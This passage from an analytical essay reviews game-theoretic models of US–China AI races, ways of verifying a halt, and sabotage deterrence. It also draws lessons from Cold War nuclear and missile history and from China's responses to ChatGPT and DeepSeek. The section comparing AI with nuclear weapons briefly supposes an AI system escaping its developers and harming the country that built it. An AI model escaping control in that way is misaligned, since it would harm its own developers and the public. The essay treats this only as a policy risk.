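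When the prize outweighs the shared cost, caution can last only if it brings more benefit than racing until AGI arrives and AGI looks distant. A demonstration that AGI is close therefore undermines caution. When the shared cost outweighs the prize, a closer AGI strengthens the case for caution in the same model. Each country can also support caution by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other does, but it can carry out that threat only if it detects the other's acceleration.

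Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and value the outcomes the same way, but officials in real governments will often interpret the same test differently. The model also leaves out any advantage of coming second, although Chinese laboratories already gain from following closely.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. The model has two states, a front-runner and a laggard, and each chooses to race or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. A state that pauses has no such risk but moves more slowly. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence on the same scale. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing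 safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.

These values produce four regions, which the paper calls worlds. In Preemption, each state fears a rival's victory more than catastrophe, and both race. In Safe Harmony, catastrophe looks so bad that each pauses whatever the other does. Trust is the coordination game, in which each pauses if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the front-runner is likely to win anyway and pauses to avoid catastrophe, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. The worked game has no counterpart to Subversion because its two states are equals.

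The formulas in the paper's appendix show how bad a catastrophe has to look before states will pause. C is the harm from a catastrophe, measured as a multiple of the value of victory. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little luck involved, both race if C is below about 1.6, and both pause unconditionally if it is above about 8.9. Between those values, each waits for the other. A leader who regards loss of control as the end of humanity would presumably put C far above 9, while one who imagines an expensive accident might put it below 1.6.

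A higher C or a smaller winner's advantage moves states away from Preemption. Uncertainty also favours pausing, because neither side can be sure that a sprint would succeed. If luck plays twice as large a part in who wins, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. States are most tempted to race when they are evenly matched. A clear lead makes it easier for the front-runner to pause, but its rival may not follow, which is a problem for any plan in which the United States builds a lead and then slows down.

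In the model, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence, and it always does so safely. Against an equally capable rival that races, it wins about 18 per cent of the time when luck plays a small part. A government that stopped altogether would have no chance of winning, so the thresholds for a real halt should be higher.

The model also assumes that safety slows development, so a state that takes more risk automatically goes faster. Doubling the risk of racing to 30 per cent lowers the threshold for pausing together from 1.6 to about 0.6, but it raises the threshold for pausing alone from 8.9 to about 21. In practice, better evidence of danger might not raise the threshold for pausing alone, because learning that a system is hard to control does not make anyone build it faster.

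Roussel and colleagues believe that the world is moving towards a stable moratorium, because expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes suggest that perceived C is rising. This evidence covers only one side of the comparison. Governments also came to expect more from AI over the same years, which would raise the winner's advantage. Safety institutes that test models without delaying them are weak evidence that any state would accept a pause. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. These points don't affect the mathematics, which shows only that a race is not inevitable.

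### Learning how strong the rival is

All three games assume that the states' abilities are known. A demonstration also reveals how close the race is, and an older group of models addresses whether that knowledge makes a race safer.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that all race and choose only how careful to be. Each team is randomly assigned an ability and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose precautions of 0.7, the project has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of disaster. Enmity measures how much each team minds a rival's success. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

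The paper's formulas give the chance of disaster for two teams at full enmity whose abilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 2. The chance is zero if neither team knows any ability, even its own, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that knows only its own ability cuts corners only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only against another weak one. If both abilities are known, even a very strong team cuts corners when its rival is close behind.

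In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to the safest condition. Researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI was, so they could not tell whether cutting corners would help them win. A striking demonstration shows everyone at once how hard AI is.

Making abilities public can also lower the risk. With half the enmity, and abilities between 0 and 0.5, the formulas give a 67 per cent chance of disaster when abilities are public and 78 per cent when they are private. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find a more general condition. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore add "decisiveness", which measures how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning.

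Learning about a rival's ability has two opposite effects. States that find they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little to gain from haste, while states that find they are close cut their precautions sharply. The second effect is stronger in a highly decisive race, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge there but safer in a less decisive race.

In the paper's main example, where enmity is close to its maximum, the balance tips when decisiveness reaches 6. At that point, a state level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 65 per cent by giving up a tenth of the full range of precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end. The contest Aschenbrenner describes, in which a few months settle everything, is highly decisive.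 If he is right, demonstrations that the two sides are nearly level are especially dangerous late in the race.

For example, DeepSeek's own scores for V4 made the race look much closer than CAISI's tests did. In a decisive race, American officials would have more reason to drop precautions if they believed DeepSeek's scores than if they believed CAISI's, even if DeepSeek's were wrong. A narrowing gap can also lead to risk-taking in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe. In that model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

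Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both states are already in the race and can choose only how carefully to run it. Their model therefore predicts how visible power affects corner-cutting, but it has little bearing on whether a government would agree to a coordinated stop. The four historical races they use to illustrate their predictions, one for each combination of a wide or narrow gap with public or private knowledge, are too few to test them.

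### Learning whether the rival has stopped

A government deciding whether to hold back needs to know whether its rival is holding back too, but a test score shows only that the rival is strong. A pause in the rival's releases is also poor evidence of restraint. Zhipu, for example, reportedly postponed its releases because it was short of computing capacity, not out of caution.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines this second kind of knowledge. In the model, each of two firms pushes a technology forward at a constant speed until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Further progress by the leading firm raises the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits, and the risk ends once both have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh say the model may also apply to states.

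If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race has a limit. At some point, going on alone is no longer worth the risk, so a firm would stop if its rival did. Either firm can then stop there and count on the other to follow. Both know this in advance, so neither goes past that point.

Slow detection removes that assurance, because a firm that stops loses ground while its rival carries on unaware. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, neither firm may ever stop, in which case disaster is certain. Quicker detection rules this out, but each firm is then tempted to stop second. Each waits for proof that the other has stopped, so the technology goes somewhat further than it would with instant detection.

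Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. When trust is low, both firms race to disaster. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both stable outcomes. Somewhat faster detection can then do harm, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, and stopping at once is no longer stable. Even faster detection makes it stable again. A partly built inspection system could have the same effect on governments, each of which might prefer to let the other stop first.

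Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study a slowdown that firms can reverse. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed pace below their maximum speed. There is no risk while the leading firm's technology stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that limit, both firms face a risk that grows as the leader's technology moves further past it. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research.

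Only racing is stable when the risk of disaster from running ahead is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and both are stable in between. In one of the paper's examples, safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development, and a firm gains twice as much profit from its own progress as it loses from equal progress by its rival. Here, pacing becomes stable when the rate of disaster reaches 0.5, and racing stops being stable above 1. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by staying within the limit.

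The paper first assumes that each firm can see what the other has built. It then adds a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. Suppose the delay is six months and both firms have promised to go at half speed. A firm that secretly goes at full speed gains three months of full-speed progress on its rival before the rival can see anything. The rival may then speed up too, but only to the same speed, so it never closes the gap, and the firm that cheated keeps its extra profits until a disaster ends them.

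A longer delay gives whoever breaks a slowdown a larger permanent lead, so hidden progress makes breaking it more attractive. At high enough risk, pacing survives any delay because a lead would not be worth the danger. At intermediate risk, it survives only if the delay is below a certain length, and at low risk it fails even if the delay is very short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. One candidate is METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do.

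The paper concerns companies that care only about profit, although Fudenberg and Koh think it might also fit competition between the United States and China. States have wider motives, and they can hide a project on a military base or attack one abroad. But the effect of delay should still apply to states, because it requires only that a lead lasts and that the rival finds out late.

These results are compatible with those of Armstrong and colleagues, because knowing a rival's ability is different from knowing its behaviour. Secrecy about ability can make a race safer, but an agreement to stop is harder to maintain if neither side can see what the other is doing. Demonstrations mostly reveal ability, whereas an agreement needs evidence of behaviour. Ideally, inspectors would report whether training had stopped without revealing how good either side's best system was. Keeping the two completely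 separate may be impossible, because an unexpectedly strong new model is one of the clearest signs that somebody has cheated.

### How much of a halt anyone could check now

Much of the technology for verifying a halt still has to be developed. In 2026, Roussel and colleagues named the lack of verification mechanisms as a practical obstacle to a moratorium. According to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter that year urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing frontier AI.

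The difficulty of checking compliance depends on what the parties agree to stop. A ban on building very large new data centres would be the easiest to check because, as Katzke and Futerman point out, satellites can detect them. A limit on training inside existing centres would be harder to check, because a building full of chips looks much the same from above whether it is training a new system or answering customers' questions. Inspectors or monitoring devices would have to go inside. A halt to all frontier research would be harder still, because a small team can improve a training method without using an unusual amount of electricity. A coordinated stop that covered only the largest sites might be realistic fairly soon, but both sides would have to accept some hidden progress.

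Abraham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their repeated game. Even when the risks outweigh the prize for both countries, cooperation works only if each can see that the other is cooperating.

### Attacking the rival's project

A government that sees a rival's AI power may also try to destroy or disable the rival's project. In the worked game, a state whose rival races alone suffers a loss of L + qC, which a successful attack would prevent. Visible power raises L, and visible loss of control raises q. These two kinds of evidence have opposite effects on the choice between racing and holding, but both make an attack more attractive.

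With stakes of 30 and a 20 per cent risk, a state that holds back alone expects −50. If it can sabotage the rival's project with an even chance of success, and success returns both states to 0, it expects −25 minus whatever it loses by carrying out the attack. Sabotage is better than doing nothing if that loss is below 25, but better than joining the race, which yields −28, only if the loss is below 3. With a 90 per cent chance of success, sabotage would be better than racing if the loss were below 23. Preventive attack should therefore appeal most to states that can attack reliably and with little loss to themselves, or that are too far behind to race.

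A threat of sabotage could also discourage racing, which is the idea behind mutual assured AI malfunction. In the same example, racing alone is worth 10. An even chance of sabotage makes it unattractive only if a successful attack also does the racer damage worth more than 10. A racer that only loses its project is no worse off than if it had held back, so it still has a reason to try. The threat also requires good intelligence, because a state cannot sabotage a project it has not found. The RAND model counts conflict between great powers as part of the shared harm from acceleration, so in that model a believable danger of war is another reason to go slowly.

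Researchers disagree sharply about how likely such an attack is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) puts the view of Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who proposed deterrence by sabotage, at the high end of likelihood and that of Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Like Mueller, Patell and Guest think a mistaken belief in a decisive advantage could by itself provoke an attack. A rival might also mistake a company's work for a government programme. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

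Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could lower this risk by convincing rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call this strategy restraint, although it would not slow AI development. For example, a president could make a public promise and lose reputation if he broke it. But a country that had gained overwhelming power might no longer care about its reputation, and a later president might want different things. The United States would be more convincing if it made itself unable to carry out such an attack, but several ways to do this depend on technology that does not yet exist.

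Rivals are easier to reassure while they are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use that advantage against them. A powerful enough demonstration could settle the first two questions, leaving rivals to rely on American intentions alone.

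## What happened when nuclear weapons and rockets were shown to work

Between 1945 and 1972, American and Soviet leaders saw several demonstrations that a new weapon worked. Archives and memoirs now reveal a good deal about what they knew beforehand, what they feared and how soon they acted. Some demonstrations led to a race within weeks, others led to agreements, usually years later, and a few led to both.

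### Hiroshima and the Soviet crash programme

On 6 August 1945 an American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima with a single bomb, and the news reached the whole world within hours. Only the United States had such a weapon. On 20 August, Stalin signed an edict of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that created a Special Committee to build a Soviet atomic bomb. He put Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the secret police, in charge of the committee and gave it its own funds. He also told Beria to organise spying on foreign uranium industries and atomic bombs.

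Stalin had known about the American project for years but had done little about it, according to the historian David Holloway in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a British report which concluded that a bomb was feasible and needed only about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. Beria suspected a trap, and the German army was approaching Moscow, so the government did not act on it. A year later, the State Committee of Defence's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942) only asked the Academy of Sciences to report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. In May 1945 the Soviet project's leaders asked for another 400 people. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

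According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Stalin and Beria waited until after Hiroshima and Nagasaki to start a full-scale programme, despite warnings from a spy at the centre of the American project. The end of the war partly explains the timing, since it freed people and materials. But Germany had already surrendered when the scientists made their modest request in May, so peace alone had not made the bomb a priority. Holloway thinks Hiroshima came as a shock because the bomb worked, was more destructive than the Soviets had expected and had a huge effect on a real city.

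Stalin did not expect an American attack soon. According to Holloway, he thought another great war might come in 20 or 30 years, but he feared that Washington would meanwhile use the bomb to dictate the terms of the peace. He therefore wanted his own bomb quickly and refused to look intimidated while he lacked one. This haste led to breakdowns at the first plutonium reactor, damage to the environment and neglect of workers' safety, according to *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (Holloway, 2004), a review of a book by the Soviet nuclear veteran Arkadii Kruglov.

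### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Because of Hiroshima, people who wanted restraint also got a hearing. Prominent physicists called for international control of atomic energy, and some called for a world government. In March 1946 a group advising the US State Department, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. The advisers doubted that inspectors alone could police rival national industries.

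Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, recalls his speech for its choice between "the quick and the dead". Baruch had added punishments that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. One week after the speech, the USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) assigned Soviet designers to develop two bombs modelled on the American ones. In July the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, with invited Soviet observers present. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year, after the Soviet Union and Poland abstained in the vote on it.

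Holloway finds it striking that Moscow and Washington held no substantive talks about the bomb between Hiroshima and June 1946. The Soviet crash programme was already ten months old when the first detailed offer arrived. The physicist Niels Bohr had wanted the Americans to tell Stalin about the bomb early and treat it as a common danger. Holloway was sympathetic to this idea when he began his research, but he came to believe that Stalin would have wanted a bomb anyway, although more openness might have left less bitterness.

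*My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of recent research on the bomb, describes Truman as only half persuaded by the case for international control and says Stalin seems never to have considered it. A better-drafted proposal might have removed some Soviet objections, but Stalin would still not have been willing to leave the Americans as the only people who knew how to build the bomb.

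### The Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in secret on 29 August 1949. American aircraft detected radioactive debris from the test within days, and Truman told the public on 23 September. The United States still had a long lead, with about 170 bombs, but most American officials had expected its monopoly to last several more years.

Some scientists and officials now urged Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, which might be hundreds of times more powerful than the atomic bomb. The General Advisory Committee, the government's senior panel of atomic scientists, met under Oppenheimer at the end of October and unanimously opposed a crash program. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They argued that the pledge could work even without inspectors, because a test could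 probably be detected from a distance. On 31 January 1950, four months after he announced the Soviet test, Truman said that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. Participants in the final meeting recalled that he asked whether the Russians could build one and decided to proceed when told they could.

Soviet scientists had been studying the weapon since 1946, helped by intelligence from the spy Klaus Fuchs. In the summer of 1949 they advised Beria to proceed, but he was busy with the atomic test and did nothing until Truman's announcement. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview, Beria asked for draft decrees as soon as the news appeared, and Stalin signed them in late February. In his covering letter, Beria admitted that the bomb would be very difficult and expensive to build, but argued that the Soviet Union needed it because its enemy would have it.

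No hydrogen bomb existed at that point, so Beria was reacting to a stated intention. A real explosion later had less effect. In November 1952 the Americans tested a ten-megaton device, equal to ten million tons of TNT, but Holloway reports that the Soviets paid it only limited attention. They did not know its yield and were not even sure that it was a hydrogen weapon. A demonstration can drive a rival's policy only if the rival can tell how powerful the technology is.

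The Soviet delay in 1949 suggests that American restraint under the pledge might have gained time. But Andrei Sakharov, who designed the first Soviet hydrogen weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness. The Soviet Union tested Sakharov's early design in August 1953 and a fully developed hydrogen bomb in November 1955. American restraint would probably have delayed those tests rather than prevented them, although Stalin's death in March 1953 might have made even a delay valuable.

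### Sputnik and the missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM. On 4 October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and radio amateurs around the world could hear its signal. The Soviets led in large rockets, but the Americans had many more nuclear weapons and long-range bombers.

The United States reacted within weeks. On 7 November the Gaither committee, a panel advising President Eisenhower, secretly warned him that the Soviet Union might soon have far more missiles than the United States. By the following autumn Washington had created NASA and a military research agency now called DARPA, and had passed a law to fund science education. In November 1958 the United States flew an ICBM over its full range. Eisenhower rejected some of the panel's costliest ideas, including a vast programme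 of fallout shelters, but John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, he recalls that secret estimates predicted several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks in his first summer at RAND, and he did not join its generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect.

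The Soviet Union did not have the hundreds of ICBMs that had been predicted. In 1961 Ellsberg learned that American intelligence had found only four operational Soviet ICBMs, all at one site, when the United States had about 40. A formal estimate that September put the number at 10 to 25 launchers, still far fewer than predicted. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, but he had decided against a crash programme in the only years when it might have given him the ability to launch a disarming strike.

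The rocket demonstration had been genuine, but American officials drew the wrong conclusions from it about Soviet numbers and intentions. A similar scare over bombers had come earlier. In the mid-1950s, American officials credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviets had about 30 of their main intercontinental jet bomber in 1956 and never built more than 93.

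### The race against Hitler

The United States had also begun its atomic bomb project to beat a rival, Germany, that was not racing to build one. German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, feared that Germany would turn the discovery into a weapon. He drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. Roosevelt approved a serious effort to explore the bomb in October 1941. At its peak, the Manhattan Project used about 0.4 per cent of American economic output in a year.

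In June 1942 the German leadership decided against an equivalent programme. German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the labour and raw materials. Holloway cites an estimate that the whole German project involved about 1,000 people. The Americans did not know about the German decision, and the Manhattan Project continued at full speed. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had no bomb programme to deter and resigned. No other scientist left for that reason. The Americans tested their bomb on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany had surrendered.

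Ellsberg considers the fear of a missile gap as unfounded as the earlier fear of a German crash programme. Both fears were false, but Szilard had much better grounds for his than analysts had for theirs in the late 1950s. German scientists had discovered fission, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists and was hiding its work during a war. In the late 1950s, the US Army and Navy doubted the Air Force's figures, and spy planes had found no large missile force.

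Someone would probably have built the bomb even if the Americans had known the truth about Germany. Britain decided in 1941 to go ahead, and Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have proceeded without American secrets, though more slowly. The mistaken race probably brought the weapon forward by years. It also meant the bomb was first demonstrated over a city, in a war, while Stalin ruled the Soviet Union.

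In both cases, correct information arrived too late to stop the programme. By 1945, scientists who had joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler had new reasons to finish the work, including the war with Japan. Kennedy's government knew by the end of 1961 that the missile gap favoured the United States, but still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Officials who learn early that a rival is holding back can decide not to begin, but a large project is much harder to stop once it has money, staff and political backing.

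### Castle Bravo and the campaign against testing

On 1 March 1954 the United States, which led the nuclear competition, tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. It exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose 23 crew members all fell ill. The radio operator died that September.

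Soviet aircraft collected debris from the explosion, which confirmed that the Americans had a powerful hydrogen weapon. Holloway thinks this seems to have triggered the work that led to the Soviet bomb of 1955. Meanwhile, the Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a halt to testing within about a month of the explosion, and tens of millions of people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons. As testing continued, scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and in children's teeth. American parents who had never worried about tests in the Pacific now had reason to worry about the milk their children drank.

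The governments took more than four years to respond with restraint. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated, although no treaty required it. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961. That October it exploded the largest bomb in history, at about 50 megatons, and the United States resumed atmospheric testing the following spring.

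Negotiators had agreed fairly easily that they could detect explosions in the air. Small underground tests were harder to detect because they could look like earthquakes on instruments. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, while the Soviets regarded more than two or three visits a year as a cover for spying. Public pressure had made a ban politically attractive but could not resolve this disagreement over verification.

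### The Cuban crisis and the treaty of 1963

In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, two governments came close to a nuclear war that neither wanted. Kennedy, whose forces were much stronger, discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and imposed a naval blockade. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles after 13 days. Kennedy later estimated that the chance of war had been between one in three and even.

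Khrushchev and Kennedy were already afraid of nuclear war, and this fear kept them from using nuclear weapons but not from taking serious risks. According to Holloway, Khrushchev saw a film about nuclear weapons in 1953 and could not sleep until he decided that nobody could ever use them. During the Cuban crisis, he and Kennedy reminded each other in letters that both understood what war would mean. Yet Khrushchev had been willing to threaten nuclear war over Berlin, and during the Cuban crisis each side worried that hardliners had taken control of the other.

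In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline so that their leaders could communicate quickly. On 5 August, more than nine years after the Bravo test, they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They avoided the dispute over inspectors by leaving out underground tests, since each side could detect tests of the other kinds from outside its rival's territory. The ban would also stop the worst of the fallout.

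The treaty was a coordinated stop to one kind of testing, but it did not stop weapons development. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and nearly all of the later ones were underground. France and China did not sign, and both continued testing in the atmosphere. The Cuban crisis made the superpowers more careful about war, but Holloway also says that Soviet leaders decided after it to match the American arsenal, because they believed Washington would not otherwise treat them as equals. Soviet forces grew very quickly through the 1960s.

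### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In the 1960s both countries developed missiles that could intercept incoming warheads. The Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow, and American tests had shown that interception was possible, at least against simple attacks. A country that struck first might use such a defence to stop the few missiles its victim had left, so its rival would have to add missiles until it could overwhelm the defence.

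When American leaders put this argument to the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in June 1967, he replied that defences saved lives. The United States announced its own system that September, and residents near the proposed sites protested against the nuclear-armed interceptors. In 1969 the Senate came within one vote of blocking a revised version. Formal talks began that November, and on 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It limited each country to two sites, with 100 interceptors at each, and a later protocol reduced this to one site.

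Much had changed since the Baruch Plan. Each side could now destroy the other even after a first strike, and their missile forces were roughly equal, so a limit would no longer keep one country at a hopeless disadvantage. Each side could count the other's launchers and large radars by satellite, without inspectors on the ground, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites. Scientists and strategists had spent a decade working out the theory of arms control, and some had moved into government.

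The treaty is the nearest nuclear precedent for giving up a possible route to a decisive strategic advantage. But the interceptors were expensive and an attacker could probably defeat them with decoys or extra warheads, so neither side was giving up a weapon it could rely on. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which then grew. By the mid-1980s, Holloway says, the world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

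### Nathan Sears on threats to all humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, looked for a general explanation of such failures in his doctoral thesis, which he defended in Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023). Its central term, "macrosecuritisation", means securitisation in which the thing that needs protection is humanity rather than a single nation. Sears defines an attempt as failed when someone with a reasonable claim to authority warns of a threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action, but states do too little to remove the danger.

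Sears surveyed ten such attempts. *Against Aschenbrenner* lists four as at least partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, the spread of nuclear weapons, and biological weapons. The other six concerned international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later campaign to declare a climate emergency, biodiversity loss, and AI. The thesis abstract, reprinted in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, describes detailed case studies of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

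Sears found that the outcome depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed or were rivals. In each case, one account presented the danger as a threat to everyone and another as a matter of national survival. Sears explains which account prevailed by how stable the balance of power was, how much influence interested groups had at home, and what leaders believed about the threat. International control failed when leaders feared the other country more than the danger to humanity. A similar condition creates Futerman's valley of doom.

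The three conditions fit the nuclear cases fairly well. In 1946 the balance was unstable, since everyone expected the American monopoly to end, and neither leader was committed to international control. By 1972 the balance was steadier, there was organised domestic opposition to missile defences, and leaders had lived through the Cuban missile crisis. But the conditions are broad enough to fit almost any outcome. It is also hard to tell which account prevailed without looking at what governments did, and if the winning account is inferred from the policy, it cannot then be used to explain the policy.

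Researchers disagree about which attempts succeeded. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, asks in *Nathan Sears* (2023) whether the Biological Weapons Convention counts as a success, since the Soviet Union signed it and then launched the largest biological weapons programme ever. He also suggests that Sears left out one success, the control of anti-ballistic missiles. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) conclude in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that no attempt to treat nuclear weapons or climate change as a threat to all humanity has succeeded.

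Nixon unilaterally ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, before there was any treaty, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans would cheat, and they secretly expanded their own programme. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections that could have corrected either side's beliefs. The halt did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop, though it did the United States little military harm because the country still had nuclear weapons.

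*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears to explain why states kept the bomb after the danger was clear. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about how serious the threat was. By the time they agreed, armies and alliances depended on nuclear weapons. These weapons also seem to prevent frequent wars but risk a rare and much worse one, so each government is tempted to leave the problem to its successors.

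### What these cases can tell us about AI

Counting how many cases led to racing and how many to restraint would be misleading. Historians remember Hiroshima and Sputnik because governments reacted strongly to them, while demonstrations that changed nothing attract less attention. Almost every case involves the same two countries, and the later decisions grew out of the earlier ones. Bravo and Cuba would also have to count as examples of both racing and restraint. The documents are better evidence of how particular leaders reasoned. In a 1950 letter, for instance, Beria gave the American project as the reason for a Soviet one.

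The clearest difference between racing and restraint is timing. Stalin took two weeks to order a crash programme and Truman took four months to approve the hydrogen bomb, but the test ban came more than nine years after the Bravo test. A government can start racing by giving orders to its own officials, whereas a coordinated stop requires a rival's consent and some way to check compliance. It is harder to say why agreement eventually became possible. Mutual vulnerability, satellites, public anger over fallout and experience of a crisis all arrived within about 15 years, and there are too few cases to tell which mattered most.

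The nuclear agreements of 1963 and 1972 limited one way of testing nuclear weapons, one defence against them and some of the rockets that carried them, but did not ban the weapons themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union signed these agreements when each already had enough weapons to destroy the other. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) adds that Cold War governments also shared safety technology to make accidental or unauthorised use less likely. A ban on superintelligence would require states to stop before any of them had it, which is closer to Baruch's proposal than to the agreements of 1972.

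AI would be harder to limit in some respects. Nuclear tests in the atmosphere spread debris that a rival could collect from thousands of miles away, but a training run leaves no such trace. Governments owned the bombs and lost no business by testing fewer of them, while companies own the leading AI systems and sell them to millions of customers. AI also improves in months, so a response as slow as the test ban would come many generations of systems too late.

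The possibility of losing control of AI, by contrast, is a reason for governments to hold back. A bomb stayed where its owners put it, and leaders could tell themselves that a larger stockpile made their country safer. Fallout was the exception, because a country's own tests harmed its people without any enemy involvement. An AI system that escaped its developers would also harm the country that built it, and could do so long before a rival caught up.

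## How governments reacted to Claude Mythos and earlier AI shocks

During the Cold War, governments built the weapons that alarmed their rivals, whereas the shocks in AI have come from private companies. Officials have often learned of these shocks from an announcement or a product launch. China changed its policy after two such launches, OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2022 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the US and Chinese governments both responded to in 2026.

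### ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1 in China

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed Chinese leaders that their companies had fallen behind. Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe Beijing's response in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment. Beijing had spent the previous two years tightening control over technology companies, partly because many in the Communist Party thought China had caught up with the United States in AI. The first official response to ChatGPT continued this tightening. In April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules requiring developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible.

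Chinese scholars objected in public, and companies such as Baidu lobbied in private. The final rules, issued that July, were much softer. The government also put off a comprehensive AI law and gave its economic planning agency a larger role in AI policy. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar, titled an analysis of the rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

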